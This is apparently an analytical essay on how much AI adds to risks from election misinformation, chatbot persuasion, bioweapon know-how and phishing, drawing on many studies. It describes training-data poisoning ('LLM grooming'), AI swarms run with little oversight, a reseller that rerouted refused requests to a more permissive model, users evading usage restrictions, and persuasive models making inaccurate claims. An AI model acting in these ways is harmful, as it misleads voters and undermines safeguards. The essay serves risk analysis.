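### The elections of 2024

Two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the subject in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), after a period in which nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote. The paper collects counts of how much election misinformation involved AI.

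| Place | What researchers counted | Share involving AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | under 1% |

These shares limit how much AI can have added to the volume of falsehoods. Even if nobody would have made the American AI examples without AI, it would have raised the total in that collection by only about 6 per cent. However, fact-checkers can count only the fakes they recognise, and a single fake can matter more than many others. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording suggested that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud. It went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Researchers have pointed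 out that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia could explain both the recording's spread and the election result, and the recording's own effect remains unclear.

Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI on these elections, but not subtle ones. That seems right, because if AI had moved voters in large numbers, polls and turnout figures would probably have shown something odd, but they wouldn't reveal a shift of a fraction of a percentage point.

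Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's analysis of 78 election deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute supports the view that AI provided little that wasn't already easy to get. They estimate that each of the deceptive deepfakes could have been imitated without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a count in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI content in the 2024 US election. But they say their argument about demand may apply best to polarised, close races in which the main parties have similar means of reaching voters, so the demand for misinformation is already met. Where one party has far more reach than its rivals, or where people can find little information about a subject, AI may still fill an unmet demand.

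*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a rival explanation for why deceptive deepfakes were rare. It found that political consultants, influencers and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to limit legal and reputational risks. In the best-known American case, which fits this explanation, a consultant hired a magician to clone Joe Biden's voice for a phone message telling people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the recording took 20 minutes and cost $1, while the consultant faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

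The two explanations lead to different predictions. If voters already have all the falsehoods they want, weaker enforcement will change little. If fear of punishment has been holding people back, deceptive deepfakes will become more common wherever enforcement is weak, and foreign propagandists, whom the courts can't easily reach, will use them first. The low numbers from 2024 fit both explanations, which is one reason to heed the warning in *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) against mistaking that year's calm for stability.

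### What AI did for one propaganda site

DCWeekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet with made-up journalists. Until 20 September 2023, its operators copied articles almost word for word from other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. After that, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, with the slant they wanted. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) could date the change because the model sometimes left notes about its instructions in the published text.

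The researchers examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and it covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then tested articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch on 880 American adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point, and the difference between them was not significant. Readers also found the website equally credible.

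So the operators apparently published many more articles with no loss of quality, although other things at the site may have changed at the same time. Wack and colleagues didn't measure how many people read the additional articles or what those readers came to believe. If the same few readers just had more articles to choose from, the harm may not have grown.

But most of the articles were probably there to make DCWeekly look like a real news outlet, not to persuade anyone. This helped its operators plant more than a dozen invented stories. One falsely claimed that Ukraine's President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Once a fake newspaper has enough articles to look convincing, more may add little. AI could be more useful for creating more fake newspapers. After the BBC exposed DCWeekly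 in December 2023, the operators quickly set up several similar sites. They might have managed that without AI, by copying articles, but if AI lets propagandists replace an exposed site in days instead of months, exposing them does less good than it used to.

### Conversations with chatbots

People are hard to persuade about politics by any method. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections at zero. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. If AI only produces more ads, there is little reason to expect them to have much effect.

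A chatbot can also respond to what a person says. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them. The effect was the difference between their ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

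Talking with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 per cent. The messages moved opinions by roughly 7 points and the conversations by roughly 10. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of their immediate effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that data from the latest US campaign will help aim future ads at very specific audiences. The experiments give little reason to expect such targeting to have much effect, although they tested conversations, not ads.

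The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, but the claims also became less reliable. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimate that a system with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. A campaign could therefore spread a lot of misinformation just by telling an AI system to be persuasive.

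People wouldn't need the best models to produce persuasive content. When Hackenburg and colleagues added a system that chose the most persuasive of several possible replies, a small, freely available model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. All the models tested date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more persuasive.

The difficulty for a propagandist is that these participants were paid to take part. They could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting. But they had already agreed to do a study. In ordinary life, a person has to notice the chatbot, choose to discuss politics with it and keep going when there is something else to do. The average effect on an audience is roughly

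share who take part × change in their opinions × share of the change that lasts

If a conversation with an AI moves participants by 10 points and 40 per cent of that shift lasts, the average lasting change across the audience is 0.04 points when 1 per cent take part and 1.2 points when 30 per cent do. Hackenburg and colleagues call participation a critical bottleneck, because nobody knows how many people would choose to have such conversations. Those who did might already agree with the message.

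The difficulty of finding an audience protects voters much less from the owner of a chatbot they already use. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that 5 to 18 per cent of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political, although people asked for facts much more often than for opinions. A company that wanted to influence its users, or a government that could pressure the company, would already have an audience. Simon and Altay expect that people would notice most such attempts and react against them, but they don't rule the possibility out.

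They also doubt that AI companions will have much political influence, because there is little evidence that people change their politics much to match a romantic partner's. That is a good reason to think that closeness alone isn't enough to change someone's politics. But few people spend years trying to convert their partner to a cause, and an AI companion could do that if its operator instructed it to.

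### Ways around the bottleneck

A propagandist who can't afford to buy an audience might try to make it look as if everyone already agrees. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) describes "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, pursue a common goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. It is the most direct challenge to the idea that cheap content can't get propagandists an audience.

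A large supply of content could help a swarm of accounts reach more people. The accounts can like and answer one another's posts so that a platform's algorithm shows them more widely. They can also join communities that already have an audience. People tend to treat agreement among independent strangers as evidence, so they may believe a claim that forty accounts seem to have reached separately, and then repeat it to their friends without being paid.

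There is little evidence that AI disinformation works, and Schroeder and colleagues describe their claims about its harms as conditional. Their main example from before generative AI is Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They stress that people had to run those accounts, which made them slow and expensive, and that AI can remove these limits. But Simon and colleagues would expect the same result if a small group of people consumes most propaganda however much there is. We can't tell from the 2016 operation which explanation is right.

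Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested one way AI could make disinformation worse. They had ChatGPT reword messages that people had copied and pasted in two real campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 US election was stolen and the other about the origins of the COVID-19 pandemic. They then showed 1,200 people either identical copies, reworded versions or unrelated posts. Compared with those who saw unrelated posts, people who saw the reworded versions thought that more people agreed with the campaign's message. Identical copies had no significant effect on this perception. But the difference between reworded and identical messages wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that rewording works better. Neither version significantly increased belief in the false claims across the whole sample.

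AI may be more useful for avoiding detection. Platforms often find coordinated accounts because the accounts post the same text, but the best available detectors failed to recognise the reworded messages as AI-generated. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, as saying that propagandists can keep altering a post slightly until some versions get past the moderators. If so, producing more content increases its reach, whether or not it is any more persuasive.

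Propagandists can also use AI to reach the audiences of legitimate news outlets. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped an Iranian operation to place almost 100 fabricated news stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The operators had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write copy good enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Simon and Altay had argued that AI can improve the quality of content but can hardly make its source more trustworthy. Here, better content gave the propagandists access to more trusted sources. We don't know how many people read or believed the stories, and human writers could have done the same work more slowly.

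Harassment needs little reach, because only the victim has to see it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that AI swarms could send politicians, journalists or dissidents constant abuse that seems to come from thousands of unconnected people. If the victim leaves public life, the attack has succeeded without changing any voter's mind, so evidence that persuasion is difficult is no reason to worry less about this harm.

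### Writing for machines

Some propaganda seems to have almost no human readers. The Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation, publishes the same articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few visitors. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that the articles are mainly meant for the software that collects text for training language models. A chatbot trained on these articles might repeat their claims to people who had never heard of the network. Researchers call this "LLM (large language model) grooming".

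Disinformation in chatbot answers would get around the limit on human attention, because chatbots already have an audience. Bode and Groome cite a survey in which only 8 per cent of US adults said they had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But AI answers also appear at the top of search results. Xinhua reports another survey in which about two in five voters had received election details from an AI search summary.

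The network's existence is good evidence that somebody is trying this, but much weaker evidence that it works. Between February and August 2026, Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots on common election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and the chatbots consistently pushed back. But reliable sources have debunked those claims many times, so models have had plenty of accurate text to learn from. Contamination is more likely to work on an obscure subject, such as a new accusation against a local official, where a few hundred copies of a propagandist's article may make up most of what has been written.

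### When people dismiss real evidence

AI can also do harm by making true things easier to deny. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage someone gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. During the 2024 US campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally had to be fake because her plane didn't reflect the people there. The Atlantic Council (2024) explains that the plane was angled away from the crowd. Thousands of people attended the rally, and journalists took their own pictures.

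This could happen without anyone making a deepfake, because people knew that convincing fakes were possible and had heard warnings about them for months. Most of the studies of 2024 counted AI-generated falsehoods, a method that misses this harm.

Politicians denied real evidence long before generative AI. Simon and colleagues mention that Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a recording of him that emerged in 2016. They argue that the success of such a denial depends mostly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the speaker. Some evidence suggests the tactic can help politicians, but Simon and Altay found no systematic research showing that the "it's just AI" defence had widely succeeded in changing major political narratives.

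General distrust may be a larger concern. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay describe, people who had seen deepfakes rated all types of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. Simon and Altay also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to be too sceptical of true news. If so, making people more suspicious could leave them less well informed, although they would believe fewer falsehoods. They might also rely more on outlets they have reason to trust, which would be an improvement.

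Chatbots haven't been much help in settling such disputes. Ahmed reports that most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including media they had made themselves.

### Correcting false beliefs

Marginal risk is a net figure, so we also have to count the falsehoods that AI corrects. Simon and Altay review experiments in which conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and their concerns about the HPV vaccine. In the conspiracy study, the model didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a covert CIA programme. This suggests that good evidence accounted for at least some of the persuasion. If so, AI might help accurate arguments more than false ones.

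However, the models in Hackenburg's experiments persuaded people while getting many facts wrong. Corrections, like propaganda, also have trouble reaching people. Researchers had again recruited and paid the participants, and a committed conspiracy theorist may avoid a chatbot known for debunking, just as many already distrust Wikipedia. Schroeder and colleagues add that honest campaigners can't respond with swarms of their own without using the deception they object to, and that platforms often reward outrage over accuracy.

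The most common benefit may be a plain answer to a practical question. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which chatbots and AI search summaries were correct about 92 to 95 per cent of the time on most questions about who could vote and when, where and how to do it. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Whether this leaves voters better informed depends on where they would otherwise have got their information. A source that is wrong one time in fifteen is better than a rumour, but probably not better than the election office's website.

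### The 2026 midterms

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that American campaigns' spending on AI-generated ads was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some were plainly fabricated, including one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards with slogans such as "Death to America". Xinhua reports that much of this content was not labelled as AI-generated.

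The 3,000-fold rise was in how much campaigns paid to promote ads made with AI. A count of the falsehoods voters saw would have been a much better test of the saturation claim. Campaigns still had to pay to reach voters, as Simon and colleagues would have predicted, and they might otherwise have spent much of the money on ordinary attack ads. The additional harm is the difference between the harm done by the ads voters saw and the harm those other ads would have done. A fabricated scene may be worse than an unflattering clip of a real speech, but we can't tell by how much from the spending total.

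Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that after heavy losses up and down the ballot, Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. These results are evidence against the idea that a party can win by producing more AI content than its opponents, and they fit the older finding that political ads of any kind have little effect.

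The ads may still have had an effect. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, or the ads might have backfired and helped him. The ads may also have led some voters to believe something false about a candidate, even if those voters still voted as they always do. An experiment that showed the ads to some voters but not others could distinguish these possibilities, especially if researchers asked people what they believed as well as how they voted.

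## Does AI add to what a weapon maker can already find?

Much of the information about making weapons is already public. Libraries have held books on explosives and poisons for decades, and scientists publish detailed research on dangerous microbes. Sceptics about AI and weapons usually point this out, but it means a chatbot adds nothing only if weapon makers are failing because they lack something else, such as skill, materials or time, and a chatbot can't help them with it.

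So this is a claim about a bottleneck, not a ceiling, and how well it holds up depends on the weapon.

### Nuclear weapons

The claim that AI cannot make a bad problem worse is strongest for nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. In less than three years they had a design the laboratory considered credible. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and no terrorist group is known to have built one.

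The obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive, depend on equipment that governments control, and are hard to hide. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, the plants that made uranium and plutonium took more than 80 per cent of the budget, and the laboratory that designed the bombs took about 4 per cent. An AI system that did all the design work for free would therefore have saved only about 4 per cent of the budget. A group without plutonium or highly enriched uranium could not build a bomb even with such a system.

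AI might still help someone get the materials. Anthropic describes a man who said he was a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He used its Claude models to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong who could supply European goods despite trade controls, and to write the requests for quotes. The goods weren't nuclear, but nuclear smugglers have to do similar paperwork. However, paperwork is a small part of building an enrichment plant, so for now the sceptics have the stronger argument.

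Biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because microbes reproduce and thousands of ordinary laboratories own equipment that a weapon maker could use. Dangerous samples are still hard to get, but most of the dispute is about skill. RAND's 2024 study and OpenAI's early test of GPT-4 both found that AI gave no significant advantage over the internet in planning a biological attack. Those results are now only of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's and neither test included laboratory work.

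### A trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work in a trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the trial the largest and longest in-person randomised trial of AI in biology.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone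 received safety training and a short course in using AI, but nobody received a protocol or help from staff.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and had a researcher on the trial, says the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. On average they had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to succeed.

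However, nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. To use more of the data, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest improvement is most likely, but AI may have reduced success by a quarter or more than doubled it.

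The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. On one core task, keeping cells alive, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers decided on the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The evidence suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped novices a little in the laboratory and probably didn't help them enormously.

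### A trial on computers

Other novices gained much more from AI when the work was entirely on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten with no scientific background answered difficult written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and most did a single longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

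AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times. That is a large gain, although novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, is actually an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

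One of the eight sets of tasks is especially relevant to the claim that the information is already public, because Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the research paper that the problem was based on. Novices with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it scored 58 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Sceptics would predict this result for people who already have the right source. But it isn't strong evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some of the models refused to help.

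Most people don't start with the right paper. In a test of practical virology, novices who could search the internet scored 5 per cent, and novices with AI scored 28 per cent. Public information was no use to the first group if they couldn't find it or didn't recognise it when they did.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a similar gain in planning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The finding comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests. The report also says that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but this is less informative than it sounds because a few of Active Site's novices succeeded without AI.

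### How both results can be right

The two trials measured different things. A chatbot can provide all that is needed to complete a question on a screen, but in a laboratory people also have to carry out its advice by hand and notice when it is wrong. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what a technique looks like. Existing tests of AI may also be tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a new test, points out that older ones use images and charts selected for scientific papers, while real experiments fail and produce ambiguous results.

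How much AI helps also depends on how much time an attacker has. Active Site's internet group had eight weeks and could attempt each task as often as they liked, so they had a chance to find what the AI group found sooner. The AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days earlier. If AI saves a novice six days, it would help an attacker who has to finish within a week much more than one who can take a year.

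The novices may also have used AI badly. In the computer trial, the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. But those who used AI more didn't do better at keeping cells alive, so just telling novices to use it more might not have helped.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many people took the Active Site result as evidence that hands-on skill is the bottleneck. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a reanalysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks that complicates this interpretation. RAND carried out the reanalysis with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers also worked on the computer trial.

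One core task required participants to choose materials from a list and decide on a method before doing any practical work. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, although many of the 56 had also requested wrong ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as if the other 44 had known what to do and failed to do it. But the notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and that another 4 had the right materials but the wrong method.

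| | Original count | Count from the notebooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| People who seemed to have a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Successes as a share of workable plans | 21% | 41% |

More than half of the people who requested materials were therefore bound to fail on their last attempt, however good their practical skills were. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. If all 60 had had a workable plan and the success rate had still been 41 per cent, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12.

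That estimate is probably optimistic. The people who arrived at a good plan may have been more careful than the rest, who might have failed even with a good plan. The estimate also covers only one of the three tasks, so doubling the successes there wouldn't necessarily double the number of people who completed all three. The figures don't show how better advice would have changed the gap between the AI group and the internet group.

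Still, bad advice is likely to be a much shorter-lived obstacle than a lack of practical skill. According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly written questions better. The null result was therefore partly due to the limits of the 2025 models, and a repeat of the trial would probably find a larger benefit. It is hard to guess how much larger, because nobody can predict from a model's answers alone how novices will use them. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year, and notes that companies released four new leading models during this one.

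If AI helped people more in the laboratory, the danger might not rise by as much. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would roughly double. This is only a judgement about a very rare event, and the forecasters had overestimated how well both groups would do in the original trial. But an attacker needs materials and a laboratory as well as skill, and the Active Site participants didn't have to obtain the materials or set up the laboratory themselves.

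### How long does the know-how take to learn?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people find hard to put into words, such as a sense of when an experiment is going wrong. The best-known case that weapon makers' need for it protects us is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of state and terrorist weapons programmes by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. She argued that even well-funded teams struggled to reproduce other people's work from written instructions, because so much of the knowledge stayed with the people who had done it and their organisations. If she is right, a chatbot that can only pass on text does not remove the main obstacle to making a biological weapon.

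In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days under supervision, or in weeks alone. Learning to follow a complete procedure reliably takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Only learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require it.

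The Active Site trial partly supports each side. Researchers had expected keeping cells alive to depend on skills learned from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it without one, which supports Jia and colleagues. However, far fewer people than expected completed the harder tasks. The reanalysis shows that some of those failures came from poor planning, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

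Jia and colleagues also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students enter a well-known biological engineering competition each year. These numbers show that basic laboratory skills are common, but they are weak evidence of how fast someone can learn alone, because most of these people had teachers.

The claim that an attack takes only basic skills weakens the case that AI is dangerous. If basic skills were enough, hundreds of thousands of people would already have them, and attacks must be rare for some other reason, such as a shortage of materials or of people who want to kill. AI that taught the same skills to more people would add to an already large group. If an attack takes expert judgement, few people are capable of it, and AI that could supply that judgement would increase their number by a much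 larger proportion. Even then, the added danger would depend on how many of the newly capable people were willing to attack.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides some evidence on whether AI can supply expert judgement. AI agents received the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and had to say what the laboratory should do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. The tasks were also unrelated to weapons.

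In the same test, Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was enough to show that the agents had the relevant knowledge. A trained scientist could often give such a hint but a novice usually couldn't, which is a reason to think that skilled people can get more out of the same model.

### People who already have a laboratory

Most of the public argument is about beginners. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. They saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less skilled people and states. The survey shows how widespread the concern is, but it doesn't measure how much AI helps someone build a weapon.

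Trained scientists already have the manual skills, and often the materials, that other people usually lack. In a 2026 test that Anthropic described in the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, and none of the plans was fully workable. The test didn't include laboratory work. Laboratory trials with experts are much harder to run because, as METR notes, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

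Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biology that could support a weapons programme but could also lead to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic banned all of the scientists, mostly for getting around its restrictions on use in certain countries. It doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

The help they received varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters blocked the riskiest biology on its better models, so the researcher had to use its weakest ones. Anthropic judged that those models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, somebody took about an hour to write a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, using the much more capable Claude Opus 5. In two cases involving toxins, the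 filters let most of the work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

None of this shows that AI brought anyone closer to a weapon. Writing a grant application in an hour saves time on paperwork, but experiments with live viruses still take months. The company selected the cases and judged the uplift itself, and it has an interest in showing that its filters work. It presents the cases as evidence that such research is going on and that the people doing it want to use American models, but says they don't show an imminent threat. It also says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain".

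One of the five cases bears on the argument that the same help is available elsewhere. A platform that resold AI access to virologists sent the requests that Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. A refusal by one company may therefore achieve little if another company's model answers. That answer may not be as good, however. The bird flu researcher could use only models that Anthropic considered incapable of expert biology.

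AI can also produce information that was never public. Bettelheim and Owens report that a Stanford team used a different kind of AI to design a virus unlike any seen in nature. Using such a design takes experts and a laboratory, so this is another way AI could help skilled people more than beginners.

AI can also do work that a weapon maker would otherwise have to hire people to do. Anthropic's report describes a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. The group already had hardware and expertise, and used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Much of what they needed was public, including the autopilot software they started from, but they were short of engineers. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours they were using Claude to work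 out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all of them, and the company has no evidence that the group produced a working weapon.

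## Had fraud already reached its limit?

Fraud as a whole was still growing when criminals began using AI, so it probably had not reached its limit. But phishing for passwords may have been close to its limit, and phishing is much of what people have in mind when they say that everyone already gets scam messages. The best argument that phishing was near its limit comes from the economics of fisheries.

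### Phishing as fishing

In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) compared phishers to trawlers on an open sea. The people who would fall for a phishing email have a limited amount of money. Once one phisher has stolen a dollar, no other phisher can, and the victim becomes more careful with whatever is left. Nobody can keep newcomers out, so they keep joining for as long as phishing pays better than their other options.

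Suppose that each phisher can steal $100,000 a year, minus $1,000 for every phisher at work.

| Phishers | Each one steals | Total stolen a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $80,000 | $1.6 million |
| 50 | $50,000 | $2.5 million |
| 70 | $30,000 | $2.1 million |
| 90 | $10,000 | $0.9 million |

If these people could earn $30,000 in an ordinary job, newcomers will join until there are 70 phishers, who steal $2.1 million between them. Suppose new software then does most of the work, so a year of phishing takes only $10,000 worth of effort. More people will join until there are 90 phishers, and the total stolen will fall to $0.9 million.

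This goes further than the saturation claim, because past a certain point easier phishing means less money gets stolen. Herley told Dark Reading that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs", and he and Florêncio concluded that the growing volume of phishing emails was a sign of poor returns and that total losses were probably falling.

The total falls in this model because phishers take money faster than the pool recovers, like a fleet that leaves too few cod to breed. But people's income doesn't depend on how much money they have left, since they get paid every month even if a phisher emptied their account the month before. If the pool refills at a steady rate, more phishing raises the total towards that rate and then keeps it there, unless victims also become much warier. The saturation claim still holds, because extra phishing adds almost nothing in the long run.

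The long run may take years to arrive, though. For a while, a rush of new phishers can take more than the pool can sustain, just as a new fleet can on a full fishing ground. Herley and Florêncio mention that competition took about four years to remove the unusually high profits of English privateers in the 1620s.

It is also hard to tell whether phishers had already reached the point where more effort would not increase the total stolen. If they could have earned $60,000 elsewhere, only 40 would have joined, and cheaper phishing would at first have raised the total. Herley and Florêncio argued that no large untouched population remained, citing an estimate that 66 per cent of people had received phishing emails. But some of the people who ignored those emails might have fallen for better ones.

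They estimated the losses in the United States at $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted survey figure. Of 165 million internet users, 0.37 per cent a year typed a password into a phishing site, and they assumed that half of those had their accounts compromised and lost $200 each. The $200 was the median loss in the survey, which they used because a few exaggerated claims can distort an average. But total losses depend on the average, which was $886. If the large losses were real, the same calculation using the average gives about $270 million.

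AI could enlarge the pool of money open to phishers, which the model assumes is fixed. Herley and Florêncio's pool excludes people who are "too savvy to fall for phishing". Suppose AI writes messages good enough to fool a second group with as much money as the first. Phishers will target that group until they earn only $30,000 each there too, doubling their total earnings from $2.1 million to $4.2 million. If AI also cuts the cost of phishing to $10,000 in both pools, the total falls to $1.8 million, less than before AI. In this model, AI does harm by making new people vulnerable, but reduces that harm by making phishing cheaper. If the pools refill at a steady rate, the harm from newly vulnerable people remains and cheaper phishing no longer reduces it.

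Herley and Florêncio thought that phishing did more damage by eroding trust in email and online shopping than through theft. That damage could keep growing with the number of messages even if phishers stole less.

### Why scammers said they were from Nigeria

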